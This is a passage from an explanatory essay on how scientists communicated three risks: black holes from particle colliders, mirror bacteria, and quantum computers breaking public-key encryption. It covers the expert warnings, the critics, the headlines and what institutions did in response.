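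The collider case also shows the value of several arguments that are unlikely to fail together. The CERN group noted that a black hole would probably lose its electric charge through a process much like the one that makes it evaporate. If Hawking was wrong and black holes last, they would probably stay charged, and the Earth would have stopped the ones made by cosmic rays. The argument from dense stars matters only if black holes last but still lose their charge.

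Some critics object that this reasoning would forbid everything, because nobody can prove that even dropping a pencil is safe. Ord and colleagues reply that nobody knows of any way for a pencil to destroy the world, so holding on to it seems just as likely to cause a disaster as dropping it. For colliders, physicists had at least described how a disaster might happen.

### "Zero" or "very small"

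As Johnson points out, CERN's language became more certain as the analysis moved up through the organisation. Giddings and Mangano found "no risk of any significance whatsoever" from black holes. The safety group, which relied on their work, wrote that there was "no conceivable danger". CERN's Scientific Policy Committee then said that the group had excluded "any possibility" of danger.

According to an unconfirmed magazine report, CERN told its staff to say the probability was "zero", not "very small". CERN clearly did want its staff to be persuasive. In August 2008 John Ellis, a member of the safety group, gave a talk intended "to provide the ammunition" for convincing others that the LHC was safe.

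There is a reasonable case for saying "zero", because physicists are reluctant to call anything impossible and the public can mistake this habit for real doubt. *Apocalypse by Particle Accelerator* (2008), a university course page, quotes a *New York Times* article in which the physicist Nima Arkani-Hamed said there was a minuscule probability that the LHC "might make dragons that might eat us up". He was explaining that quantum physics gives almost everything some probability, and that the fears had no merit. The blog Preposterous Universe compares the risk to the chance that a jar of pasta sauce contains a virus that will wipe out humanity. People do not mention that chance when they cook dinner, so mentioning a "very small" risk only for colliders makes colliders sound unusually dangerous. "Very small" also fails to satisfy people like Lloyd Lueptow, who argued in eSkeptic that the only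 acceptable risk is zero when the Earth is at stake, a standard that no activity could meet if people applied it literally.

The main argument against calling the probability zero is that the reasons for doing so kept changing. In 1999 the Brookhaven reviewers called a collider powerful enough to make dangerous black holes "a pipe dream" for the foreseeable future. Two years later, respected physicists were suggesting that the LHC might make black holes constantly. CERN then relied on the argument that such black holes would evaporate, and later on the fact that dense stars have survived. The conclusion that colliders are safe stayed the same, but someone who had heard each argument presented as certain would have reason to doubt the next. The physicist Francesco Calogero, who agreed that RHIC could not make black holes, complained in 2000 that most of his colleagues seemed more concerned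 with public relations than with complete objectivity.

Certainty also led to a bad argument. Ellis told CERN staff that the LHC would prove the safety group right within weeks of starting up. But Giddings and Mangano themselves calculated that a stable black hole might take 300,000 years or more to consume the Earth. The LHC has now run for years without harm, which is evidence against a quick disaster but not a slow one.

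"Zero" accurately describes what established physics predicts, but it overstates how sure anyone can be. A spokesperson could instead say that, according to everything physicists know, the collider cannot destroy the Earth, and that even if they are wrong about black holes, the survival of very dense stars is separate evidence that it is safe. This answer is longer, but it remains true if one of the arguments fails.

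## Mirror bacteria: researchers who warned about their own field

Most of the people who feared the colliders were outsiders, and the physicists who worked on the machines reassured them. But some of the researchers working toward mirror bacteria joined the people warning against them. In December 2024, a group of 38 scientists asked that nobody create such bacteria unless someone could show that they would be safe. Nobody has made one yet, and most experts think it would take another ten to thirty years.

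### What a mirror bacterium would be

A left hand and a right hand have the same parts, but you can't turn one to match the other. Many molecules also come in two mirror-image forms, a property chemists call chirality, or handedness. Living things use only one form of most of their important molecules. They build DNA from right-handed units and proteins from left-handed ones. In a mirror bacterium, all these molecules would have the opposite handedness. Evolution works in small steps and could not reverse everything at once, so a mirror bacterium could only come from a laboratory.

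On its own, a mirror bacterium would function just as well as the ordinary bacterium it copied. But living things often interact through molecules that have to fit together. In Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, Katarzyna Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, compared the problem to her left glove not fitting her right hand. Immune cells detect invaders with receptors that also have a handedness, and these might not fit a mirror bacterium. Bacteria regularly slip through small breaks in the skin and gut, and a healthy immune system clears them. If it failed to notice mirror bacteria, they might multiply until they killed their host. Outside the body, the viruses that attack ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror ones, and many predators might be unable to eat them.

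Mirror bacteria would also have a handicap, because much of the food around them would have the wrong handedness. They could still live on nutrients that have no handedness. Much of the debate over how dangerous they would be is about whether escaping their natural enemies would make up for having less usable food.

### How the researchers changed their minds

In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest ambitious projects for the US National Science Foundation. *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) reports that they chose mirror bacteria, which they hoped could make new kinds of drugs. "Everybody—everybody—thought this was cool," recalled John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute. That year the foundation awarded two grants for designing and building mirror cells, which together were worth nearly $4 million (Congressional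 Research Service, 2025). Chemists at Purdue University had pointed out in 1992 that normal life would be unable to attack mirror organisms. But no immunologist attended the 2019 meeting, and nobody had seriously examined the problem.

Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, began to examine the risk from mirror bacteria with money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on catastrophic risks. In February 2022 he described his fears to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, hoping that Relman would find a mistake. Relman could not, and neither could the ecologists and immunologists he consulted. A growing group then spent late 2023 and early 2024 trying to disprove the hypothesis that mirror cells would threaten human existence.

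Timothy Hand, an immunologist, was not worried at first, because the body can make antibodies against almost any shape. He changed his mind after realising that the immune system might fail at a much earlier step, detecting the bacteria. Glass came to believe that his own work of the past 20 years "could be setting the world up for this incredible catastrophe". Adamala, who had shared in the 2019 funding, stopped working toward mirror cells. Both signed the warning, which was easier to believe because they were warning against their own research.

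### What the 38 scientists wrote

Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) published their warning, *Confronting risks of mirror life*, in *Science* alongside a 299-page technical report. They wrote that they "cannot rule out" mirror bacteria spreading through many ecosystems and causing lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. They did not trust containment, because laboratories have accidents and someone could remove any safeguard built into the bacteria. Drugs and other countermeasures would protect only a fraction of what was at risk.

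The researchers wrote that the capability to create mirror bacteria was "likely at least a decade away" and would need large investments and major technical advances. They said that most of them had been sceptical at first, called their analysis "necessarily uncertain", and said they would welcome contrary evidence. Michael Kay, one of the signers, said in a statement quoted by IFLScience that "we don't have enough information to make a definitive estimate" of the risk.

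The *Science* article gives no probability of disaster. "Cannot rule out" could describe a chance of one in three or one in a million, so readers could not tell how worried to be. But the signers' recommendation does not depend much on the exact figure. They argued that mirror bacteria would bring little benefit, because chemists can make useful mirror molecules in other ways. If so, even a small chance of catastrophe is a good enough reason not to create the bacteria.

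The researchers asked governments and funders not to permit or pay for research aimed at creating mirror bacteria. They also wanted to stop anyone from making a complete set of a mirror bacterium's genes or proteins. They recommended no new restrictions on making mirror molecules for other purposes, such as drugs. They called for measured preparation, although the harm they described was as frightening as any in a message of alarm.

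### The 1974 pause and Asilomar

Biologists had warned about their own research before. In the early 1970s they learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different species. Katja Grace notes in a case study that the technique was only a few years old and advancing quickly. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and colleagues published a letter asking scientists to pause two kinds of experiment. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, one kind gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, and the other joined genes from animal viruses to DNA that bacteria carry. The letter also advised that experiments joining animal DNA to bacterial DNA should "not be undertaken lightly".

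The letter was much calmer than the mirror-life warning. Berg's group feared infectious DNA whose properties "cannot be completely predicted in advance", a phrase quoted in *Trust in Science*, but they did not describe mass extinction. They asked for a voluntary pause until scientists could meet to discuss the risks, which they did in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California. The participants agreed that containment should match the estimated risk of each experiment and defined four levels of physical containment. Most of the research could then go ahead. The mirror-life signers also considered containment but rejected it because a single escape might be irreversible. In 2024 they asked colleagues to give up, perhaps permanently, work that nobody could yet do, whereas Berg's group had asked for a pause of only a few months in work that was already possible.

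Scientists often hold up Asilomar as a model of self-regulation. The historian Luis Campos told Ornes that it was "incredibly messy and human", and that participants did not start drawing up guidelines until lawyers mentioned liability. Alexander Capron, who attended, recalls in WBHM's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* that participants were mostly excited about the work they were going to do.

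The scientists' warning also led to a political fight they had not wanted. By 1977 legislators were trying to control the research, and activists and some scientists wanted to ban it. The geneticist James Watson had served on the committee behind the 1974 letter, but Distillations, a history of science magazine, quotes him calling the pause "a silly emotional response". Twenty years after the conference, Berg and Singer (1995) instead credited it, in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, with opening an exceptional era for science and for public discussion of science policy.

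Later experience mostly supports Watson about the danger. The US National Institutes of Health issued strict rules in 1976 and began relaxing them a few years later. Recombinant DNA then became routine under much looser rules, and no known epidemic followed, which makes it hard to credit the strict rules for the lack of harm. Berg's group did not have this evidence in 1974. The pause they asked for lasted only about seven months, so even if the alarm was false, it did fairly little harm.

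If every laboratory heeds the warning about mirror bacteria, no one will ever make one, so nobody will find out whether they would have been dangerous.

### The critics' case

The most detailed criticism comes from Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China who makes mirror-image molecules. Zhu (2025) argued in *Nature* that mirror organisms lie "well beyond the reach of present-day science". His group needed nearly four years to make one large piece of a mirror protein, and a bacterium has hundreds or thousands of different components. Nobody can yet assemble even an ordinary living cell from its parts. Adamala has said that building a mirror bacterium does not depend on breakthroughs that might never happen, and that she could list the steps it needs. She and the other signers also thought it would take at least a decade, so she and Zhu disagree less than it may seem.

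They disagree more about what to do in the meantime. Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas, told Scientific American that the proposal was "like banning the transistor" out of worry about cybercrime 30 years later. Zhu suggests waiting until someone builds an ordinary self-replicating cell from its parts. A mirror version would be much harder to build, so he thinks governments would still have time to pass rules. In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) reply that there are few reliable early warning signs and that laws and treaties take a long time. Containment might also become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. Zhu's plan works only if governments can agree on rules and enforce them before anyone gets from an ordinary synthetic cell to a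 mirror bacterium. A funder can change its policy quickly, but a treaty that includes rival powers could take many years, so it makes sense to start on the treaty first.

Critics also doubt that mirror bacteria would be dangerous. Ellington thinks they would compete badly with ordinary bacteria, and ranks them at "about position 382" on his list of threats to humanity. Other critics point out that some complex sugars occur in both left- and right-handed forms, even in disease-causing microbes, and that the immune system can recognise both. A whole mirror bacterium might therefore provoke a stronger immune response than a mirror protein does alone.

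In May 2026 the modelling paper *Ecological constraints to mirror life* concluded that mirror organisms were "highly unlikely" to become widespread because they would lack food and lose out to established species. Agashe, Binder and colleagues (2026) replied in *Comment on "Ecological constraints to mirror life"* that this conclusion depended on what killed the bacteria in the models.

Suppose that every 100 ordinary bacteria in a lake produce 50 new ones a day and lose 50, 40 of them to predators and viruses. Mirror bacteria find less food, so 100 of them produce only 20. If predators and viruses cannot harm them, they lose only 10, and their numbers grow by 10% a day. If predators and viruses kill them at the same rate as ordinary bacteria, they lose 50 and soon die out.

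The modellers accepted that mirror bacteria could invade if predators killed only their competitors, but thought this would happen mainly in damaged ecosystems or with unusually strong predators. Agashe and colleagues replied that predators and viruses are a leading cause of bacterial death in many healthy waters and soils. Their reply shows that the models do not establish a general barrier to invasion. Whether mirror bacteria would spread is still uncertain, because nobody has observed how real predators would respond to them.

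Esvelt went too far when he told Ornes that nobody had seriously challenged the hypothesis that mirror life could wipe out everything. At a workshop in September 2025, summarised in the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), one speaker said that significant evidence for assessing the threat was lacking, and others wanted research to reduce disagreement among experts. Some of that research would be safe, because immunologists can study how the body responds to mirror molecules without making anything alive. Both the signers and some of their critics recommend this safe research.

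Another objection is that the warning could hold back useful medicine. Companies and universities are developing dozens of mirror molecules as possible drugs, which last longer in the body and provoke a milder immune response. The signers exempted this work, so the conflict is over the mirror ribosome, a reversed version of the machine that makes proteins in cells. Zhu wants to build one because it could greatly speed up drug discovery. Adamala would stop short of building one because she thinks going from a mirror ribosome to a mirror organism would be fairly straightforward. Even Ellington suggested at the workshop that the mirror ribosome might be a red line. Medicine would lose more by giving up mirror ribosomes than by giving up mirror bacteria, so the decision about ribosomes depends more on how likely a disaster is.

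A public warning could also give the idea to someone who wants to cause harm. Kalra and colleagues mention that some people might pursue mirror life because they believe they could control it as a weapon. But the idea was in print long before 2024, and a 2010 *Wired* article discussed the possible destruction of life. Staying silent was also risky because, according to Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*, the researchers behind the technical report expected well-intentioned research to produce mirror life eventually if nobody raised serious concerns. Publicity seems the smaller risk while the work still needs large teams and budgets, but that could change if the work becomes cheap.

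### What institutions did

Institutions responded quickly. By spring 2026, UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee had recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror organisms, and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and other funders had said they would not pay for research leading to such organisms. According to the Wikipedia article *Mirror-image life*, experts convened by the UK Government Office for Science also recommended preventing the development of mirror organisms that could replicate. In a March 2026 brief on the risks, the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board called for countries to agree on "red lines" well before mirror life became feasible. In July, Kalra and colleagues urged the United States to commit to never developing mirror life and to work with China on shared restraint.

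In *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*, Imperiale and Casadevall (2026) applied a method they had designed for judging risky experiments on infectious agents, and reached much the same conclusion as the signers. The US National Academies held their workshop at the request of the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a nonprofit that some of the signers had helped to found. The Academies published a summary of individual speakers' views but took no position.

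These were recommendations and funding decisions, and they were easy to comply with. BBC Science Focus reported in July 2026 that no research group was known to be working on a mirror organism. The harder decisions, about mirror ribosomes and other steps toward such an organism, have not been made.

### What the headlines left out

Stanford University (2024) announced the warning calmly, describing mirror life as "far in the future". Many headlines were more frightening. In September 2025 *USA Today* ran "Scientists fear microscopic 'mirror life' could wipe out humanity", and a reader complained in Slashdot's *Scientists Discuss Next Steps to Prevent Dangerous 'Mirror Life' Research* that three-quarters of the article was "DANGER DANGER DANGER". The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* gave an estimate of ten to thirty years and about half a billion dollars for developing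 the technology, but only below the headline. In November 2026 Nield (2026) used a similar headline, *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity*. Days later *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) still put the technology ten to thirty years away.

The word "could" makes these headlines defensible, but they omit the date and the fact that someone would first have to build the organism. The Russian newspaper AiF (2026) went further, citing *The Economist* to report that scientists were getting close to creating dangerous mirror life. Journalists were not solely responsible for the tone, since Relman had told an audience of microbiologists that widespread mirror bacteria would mean "a pandemic of unprecedented scale".

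In *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*, Cara (2026) put that question to experts. One answered "Not at all", because nobody had come close to making mirror life. Another was terrified that if it ever got out, "that's it, we're done". Both could be right, since the first was talking about how close the technology is and the second about what would happen if mirror life escaped.

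## Quantum computers and encryption: a distant threat whose date moved closer

A quantum computer uses the physics of atoms and other very small things to do certain calculations that no ordinary computer could finish in a useful time. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could break the encryption that protects most of the internet. For decades people joked that such machines were always ten years away. In spring 2026, some respected specialists said that one capable of breaking encryption might exist by about 2030. The expected date for mirror bacteria has barely changed since 2024, but the date for quantum computers moved closer while people were still arguing about how to prepare.

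### How public-key encryption works

In older forms of encryption, the same secret key locks and unlocks a message, so two people have to share a key before they can write to each other. Public-key encryption avoids this by giving each person a pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with a person's public key, but only that person's private key can decrypt it. A shopper can therefore send her card number safely to a website she has never visited. Key pairs also make digital signatures possible. For example, a phone maker signs a software update with its private key, and the phone checks the signature with the public key before installing the update.

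RSA, one of the oldest public-key systems, relies on two prime numbers being easy to multiply but hard to recover from their product. Suppose Bob picks the primes 3 and 17. He publishes their product, 51, along with the number 5. To send him the number 7, Alice multiplies five sevens together, which gives 16,807, divides by 51 and sends the remainder, 28. Bob's private number is 13. He multiplies thirteen 28s together, divides by 51 and gets a remainder of 7, which is Alice's message. Bob worked out the 13 from his two primes, and anyone who discovers that 51 is 3 × 17 can do the same.

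A small number such as 51 is easy to factor by hand, but the common RSA-2048 standard uses a product of about 617 digits. The best known attack with ordinary computers would take about 2¹¹² operations, according to *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026). A billion computers, each doing a billion operations a second, would need more than 150 million years. Many newer systems, including Bitcoin, instead use elliptic-curve cryptography, which relies on a different mathematical problem and has much shorter keys.

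Shor's algorithm turns factoring into a search for a repeating pattern. Take the powers of 4, which are 4, 16, 64, 256 and so on, and divide each by Bob's 51. The remainders are 4, 16, 13 and 1, and then they start again, so the pattern repeats every four steps. Now raise 4 to half that number of steps: 4² = 16. The numbers on either side of 16 are 15 and 17. The first shares the factor 3 with 51 and the second shares the factor 17, which gives away Bob's primes. (Some starting numbers don't work, in which case the attacker tries another.)

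For a 617-digit number, the pattern is far too long for an ordinary computer to find. A quantum computer can work on a combination of all the steps at once and make them interfere, like overlapping waves, so that the pattern's length stands out. A version of the same method breaks elliptic-curve cryptography. Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in the Quantum World*, compared it to a universal lock pick. Longer keys would not stop it, but they would protect the older kind of encryption that uses one shared key.

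### Why the danger starts before the machine exists

Someone who cannot read an encrypted message today can keep a copy until a quantum computer can decrypt it. The Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2023 Executive Summary* calls this "Harvest Now, Decrypt Later". The remedy is post-quantum cryptography, which runs on ordinary computers but uses mathematical problems that quantum computers are not known to solve quickly. Switching to it does not protect messages already copied.

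Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo in Canada, expressed the timing as an inequality. Let *x* be the number of years that data must stay secret, *y* the number of years an organisation needs to switch, and *z* the number of years until a code-breaking quantum computer exists. There is a problem if

*x* + *y* > *z*

Suppose a hospital's records must stay secret for 7 years, switching to new encryption takes 8 years, and a quantum computer that can break the old encryption arrives in 10. Some records can still be exposed, even though the hospital finishes switching two years before the computer exists. A record sent in year 8, just before the switch is complete, must stay secret until year 15, but anyone who copied it can read it from year 10. The same problem affects everything sent with the old encryption after year 3. The hospital cannot finish switching by then,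 but it can reduce the damage by switching its most sensitive records first.

Signatures are different because nobody can forge one until the machine exists. For most of them *x* is zero, and the hospital has two years to spare. Under the same forecast, an organisation can therefore be late in replacing its encryption but still have time to replace its signatures.

In 2015, Mosca recommended an "ounce of prevention", by which he meant finding the weak points and preparing for a switch. He said that an immediate and drastic overhaul was unnecessary.

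### What the experts expected

The hospital's calculation assumed that the machine would arrive in exactly ten years, but nobody knows the date. Mosca (2017) listed some of his own forecasts in a conference talk. In 1996 he expected "20 qubits in 20 years" (qubits are the basic units of a quantum computer). In 2015 he gave a one in seven chance that someone would break RSA-2048 by 2026, and a one in two chance by 2031. Nobody had broken RSA-2048 by November 2026, as he had thought most likely.

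In 2015, the security specialist Bruce Schneier withdrew his prediction that practical quantum computers were 30 to 40 years away. The NSA, the American agency that makes and breaks codes, was planning to replace its encryption as if these computers would come much sooner. Schneier (2015), in *NSA Plans for a Post-Quantum World*, said he was "deferring to their expertise".

Mosca and his colleague Marco Piani have surveyed experts since 2019, asking how likely it is that someone will build a quantum computer that can break RSA-2048 in 24 hours. The experts choose from ranges of probability, so each survey produces a low average from the bottom of the ranges and a high average from the top. The high average for the next ten years was 27% in 2022 and 31% in 2023. *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024 Executive Summary* gave 19–34% for ten years. *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025* gave 28–49%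 for ten years and 51–70% for fifteen.

The fifteen-year figure is the one that matters to the hospital, because some of its records will be exposed if the machine arrives at any time in the next 15 years. If the experts are right, that will probably happen, even though the machine may well take longer than ten years.

The survey is fairly weak evidence. Marin Ivezic, who runs a consultancy on quantum security, examined the latest edition in a commentary also titled *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025* (2026). Only 26 experts answered, down from 37 two years earlier, and none worked in China. One answer range ran from 30% to 70%, so Ivezic suspected that a few changed answers could explain much of the 15-point rise in the high average. That would seem to explain only part of the rise, since the high average would go up by less than five points if three of the 26 moved into that range from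 the one below. But the panel also changes from year to year, and the estimates have not risen steadily. The surveys of 2019 to 2021 gave higher chances of a machine by the mid-2030s than the ones just after them.

Mosca and Piani also have a declared commercial interest, because their company, evolutionQ, sells products that protect against quantum computers. The experts gave their answers before early 2026, when a series of papers sharply reduced estimates of how large a quantum computer would have to be to break encryption.

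### How the machine shrank

Qubits make frequent errors, so engineers plan to combine many physical qubits into one reliable "logical" qubit. Breaking today's public-key encryption would take between one thousand and a few thousand logical qubits. The number of physical qubits is much larger and depends on the error-correction method. In 2019 researchers estimated that breaking RSA-2048 would take 20 million physical qubits. In May 2025 Craig Gidney of Google, who had worked on that estimate, reduced it to fewer than a million.

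Within days of each other in March 2026, two groups published estimates of what a quantum computer would need to break elliptic-curve cryptography. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, found a more efficient version of Shor's algorithm (*Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, 2026). They calculated that a machine with fewer than half a million physical qubits could break a key in minutes, fast enough to steal some cryptocurrency payments before they are confirmed. They thought it unwise to publish the method, so they released a zero-knowledge proof, which lets others check that the method exists without learning what it is.

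The second group, from the start-up Oratomic and the California Institute of Technology, improved the error correction. In *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits*, Cain, Xu and colleagues (2026) proposed a computer made of single atoms that lasers can move around. Because any atom can interact with any other, the computer's memory would need only about three physical qubits for each logical one, while common designs need hundreds.

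Using fewer qubits makes the computation slower. Cain and colleagues assumed that each round of error checking would take a thousandth of a second, a thousand times longer than in Google's design. Their fastest version needs about 26,000 qubits and ten days to break one key. The smallest version, with the 10,000 qubits in the title, would take roughly a hundred times as long, or nearly three years.

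Three more estimates followed in the autumn. Heffernan (2026) lists them in *Quantum Computing in November 2026*, an article that also promotes his company's post-quantum software. Two came from the quantum computer companies IonQ and Alice & Bob, and the third from Iceberg Quantum, which published its figures on a website without a paper.

| Published | Team | Encryption | Physical qubits | Time to break one key |
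|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Gidney and a colleague | RSA-2048 | 20 million | 8 hours |
| May 2025 | Gidney | RSA-2048 | under 1 million | about a week |
| March 2026 | Google | elliptic curve | under 500,000 | minutes |
| March 2026 | Oratomic | elliptic curve | about 26,000 | about 10 days |
| September 2026 | IonQ | elliptic curve | 19,397 | 25.7 days |
| October 2026 | Iceberg Quantum | RSA-2048 | 72,000 | 3.7 days |
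| October 2026 | Alice & Bob | RSA-2048 | 22,593 | 3.14 days |

The estimated number of qubits needed to break RSA-2048 fell almost 900-fold in seven years, but the machine did not become 900 times easier to build. The designs use different kinds of qubit, and some of the smaller ones need parts that nobody has made to work together. The Alice & Bob figure comes from *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026), and it doubles to about 45,000 under a less favourable assumption in the same paper. Gidney's estimate assumes that no qubit is defective, as Ivezic pointed out in *Qubit Yield Is Missing From Headline CRQC Estimates*.

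Existing machines are still far smaller than they would need to be to break encryption. Heffernan reports that a leading computer from Quantinuum has 98 qubits and one from IBM has 120. Researchers have run error-corrected calculations on up to about 500 atoms, and have held 6,100 in place without using them to compute. The expected date moved closer largely because theorists reduced the number of qubits they think an attack would need.

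Farkas (2026) reported the October result for ScienceAlert under the headline *A Quantum Computer Could Crack Major Internet Encryption in Just 3 Days*. Three days is how long the calculation would take on a computer that nobody has built, but someone who reads only the headline could mistake the figure for a forecast.

### Google's 2029 deadline

On 25 March 2026, a few days before the two papers came out, Google announced that it would finish moving to post-quantum cryptography by 2029. Google's *Quantum frontiers may be closer than they appear* cites progress in hardware, error correction and estimates of the machine's size. The new date was ahead of the NSA's target of 2031 and other American agencies' target of 2035, according to Security Boulevard's *Google Aggressively Targets 2029 to Migrate Fully to PQC* (2026). The digital rights group EFF called the change "not altogether unexpected",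 since engineers had been working on the switch for years.

Google's 2029 date is a deadline for finishing the work, and the company gave no probability that the machine would exist by then or by any other year. But it did say that it was giving priority to signatures, which are in no danger until the machine exists. The internet company Cloudflare concluded that Google was worried about a machine as early as 2030. That is a reasonable inference, but Google had already added post-quantum encryption to its Chrome browser, so signatures may have been the largest job left.

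Some journalists treated the deadline as a forecast. The Tom's Hardware article *Go maintainer joins collective klaxon about encryption-breaking quantum computers* said that quantum computers could break most, and perhaps all, of today's encryption within about three years.

### Aaronson and Valsorda call for urgency

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, has written a popular blog about quantum computing since 2005 and often criticises companies for exaggerating. Aaronson recounts in *More on whether useful quantum computing is "imminent"* that after one such post, an investor in IonQ promised to campaign until the university fired him. People who knew his record had reason to pay attention when he issued a warning in April 2026.

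Aaronson, in *Will you heed my warnings NOW?*, reported that some of the most reputable people in quantum hardware and error correction, whom he did not name, were telling him that a code-breaking machine "ought to be possible by around 2029". He added that they might be too optimistic and wrote, "I'm not a timing guy". He was more certain that the companies building the machines had no plans to slow down while everyone else improved their security. "This post is your warning," he wrote, and asked readers to start switching to quantum-resistant encryption and to urge their employers to do the same.

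Aaronson said he was sounding the alarm, and his tone was alarming, but he asked for the same thing as people who advise measured preparation. When a reader observed that he and his co-authors had not called a disaster inevitable in a recent paper on cryptocurrency, Aaronson agreed. He did not know for sure that one would happen, but he thought the risk was clear enough to justify switching to quantum-resistant cryptography.

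Gidney commented below the post that it was "maddening" how long people kept choosing vulnerable encryption. Bitcoin launched with it in 2009, 15 years after Shor's discovery. He added that the main excuse was that post-quantum cryptography had no official standards until 2024.

Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the cryptography code for the programming language Go, had changed his mind earlier that month. In *A Cryptography Engineer's Perspective on Quantum Computing Timelines*, Valsorda (2026) admitted that he did not understand all the physics in the March papers, but he thought this did not matter because his job was to manage risk for the people who rely on his software. He wrote that the right question about a code-breaking quantum computer (CRQC) was "are you 100% sure a CRQC will NOT exist in 2030?", not whether anyone could be sure that it would, as other engineers were asking. He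 could not see how a non-expert could listen to the specialists and still put the chance below 1%.

Valsorda had been drafting an article that recommended replacing encryption at once but taking more time over signatures. The new signatures are much larger, and engineers designed most internet systems for small ones. He abandoned the draft because he no longer thought there was time for a slower change to signatures.

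### Back and Carter quarrel over Bitcoin

Bitcoin uses elliptic-curve signatures to prove who owns each coin, so a thief with a quantum computer that could break them could forge a signature and take the coins. After an upgrade, owners of active accounts can move their coins to safer accounts, but nobody can do that for coins whose owners have died or lost their keys. Babbush and colleagues count 1.7 million bitcoins in an old type of account that leaves the public key exposed.

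Adam Back runs Blockstream, a Bitcoin technology company. In an interview covered in Bitcoin Magazine's *Adam Back Says Quantum Threat to Bitcoin Is Decades Away*, he called the quantum threat to Bitcoin "decades off", though he was not certain of the timing. He noted that the biggest quantum calculation of this kind so far was factoring 21. He still wants Bitcoin to adopt new signatures gradually, starting now, so that people have plenty of time to move their coins, and his company's researchers are working on it.

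Nic Carter, a partner at the investment firm Castle Island Ventures, thinks Bitcoin's developers are moving far too slowly. He and Back quarrelled on X in December 2025, after Carter explained why his firm had invested in Project Eleven, a start-up that works on protecting Bitcoin from quantum computers. Back accused him of making "uninformed noise" and trying to move the market, and said developers were quietly doing the work. Carter replied that he had already disclosed the investment and that many developers were in denial.

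Back and Carter both wanted Bitcoin to prepare, but disagreed about how fast and how publicly it should do so. Keeping quiet has some merit, because a currency depends on confidence. Babbush and colleagues warn that unsupported estimates of a quantum attack can harm a cryptocurrency, and they took care to list the parts of Bitcoin that quantum computers do not threaten.

But Bitcoin cannot complete the switch quietly, because it has no management that can order an upgrade. Its users have to agree on one, and then millions of them have to move their own coins, which they won't do unless someone persuades them that it matters. Narula (2026), in *bitcoin and quantum computing*, calculates the danger by multiplying the chance that the machine appears by a given date by the chance that Bitcoin has not upgraded by then. She reports that a co-author of the Google paper would not bet against a 10%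 chance of a machine by 2030. If there were a 50% chance that Bitcoin had not upgraded by then, the danger would be 5%. Publicity may reduce the danger by making a timely upgrade more likely, though it cannot change the chance that the machine appears.

### The people who doubt the machine will work

Back's remark about factoring 21 is a mild version of a common joke. In 2025 Peter Gutmann, a computer scientist at the University of Auckland, and a colleague published a parody in which they matched the factoring records of quantum computers with an old home computer, an abacus and a dog. Their serious complaint was that experimenters had chosen numbers that were especially easy to factor or had used the answer to simplify the problem.

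That is a good reason to ignore the records, but it doesn't help much in predicting when a code-breaking machine will arrive. Aaronson, whom Valsorda quotes, compares asking when a quantum computer will factor 35 to asking the Manhattan Project's physicists in 1943 when they would produce a small nuclear explosion. They had to solve most of the problems before they could produce any explosion. Similarly, engineers need reliable error correction before they can run Shor's algorithm properly on any number, and after that they might move quickly from small numbers to large ones. Error rates are more informative, and they have been improving.

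The Israeli mathematician Gil Kalai has a deeper objection, which is that he thinks error correction will never work well enough. In April 2026 he explained his two main arguments to Yuval Boger, an executive at the quantum computer company QuEra. One is a conjecture that errors in linked qubits tend to happen together, in bursts that error correction cannot handle. The other starts from the mathematics of small, noisy quantum computers, which Kalai believes can do only very simple calculations. Error correction is harder than that, so he expects efforts to reduce noise to stall before error correction becomes possible.

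Unlike many sceptics, Kalai makes predictions that experiments can test. He accepts that Google's 2019 claim to have outperformed ordinary computers would refute his second argument if it holds up, but he has studied the experiment and considers it unreliable. *Scott Aaronson's View of my View About Quantum Computing* (Kalai, 2026) reprints, with Kalai's replies, an interview in which Aaronson answers that a dozen experiments by other groups have reached the same conclusion as Google. Those experiments make Kalai's position much harder to defend. Kalai has not conceded, but he told Boger that his case was "not an ironclad argument" and that policy should follow the scientific consensus. He was talking about research funding, but the same principle would favour replacing vulnerable encryption.

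According to Aaronson, the computer scientist Leonid Levin regards quantum computing as "100% a hoax and garbage", and 25 years of experiments have not changed his mind.

Others expect a code-breaking quantum computer eventually but think 2030 is too early. *Quantum computing and blockchains*, published by the cryptocurrency investor a16z crypto, states that public progress does not support claims of such a machine before 2030. That judgment relied on an older estimate that the machine would need hundreds of thousands to millions of qubits, so it is weaker now, though even 20,000 good qubits would be far more than anyone has.

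### What Valsorda's question settles

Valsorda's figure of 1% is more useful than his question, which, taken literally, requires complete certainty. Nobody can be 100% sure that a particle collider is safe either, and that standard would require preparing for almost anything.

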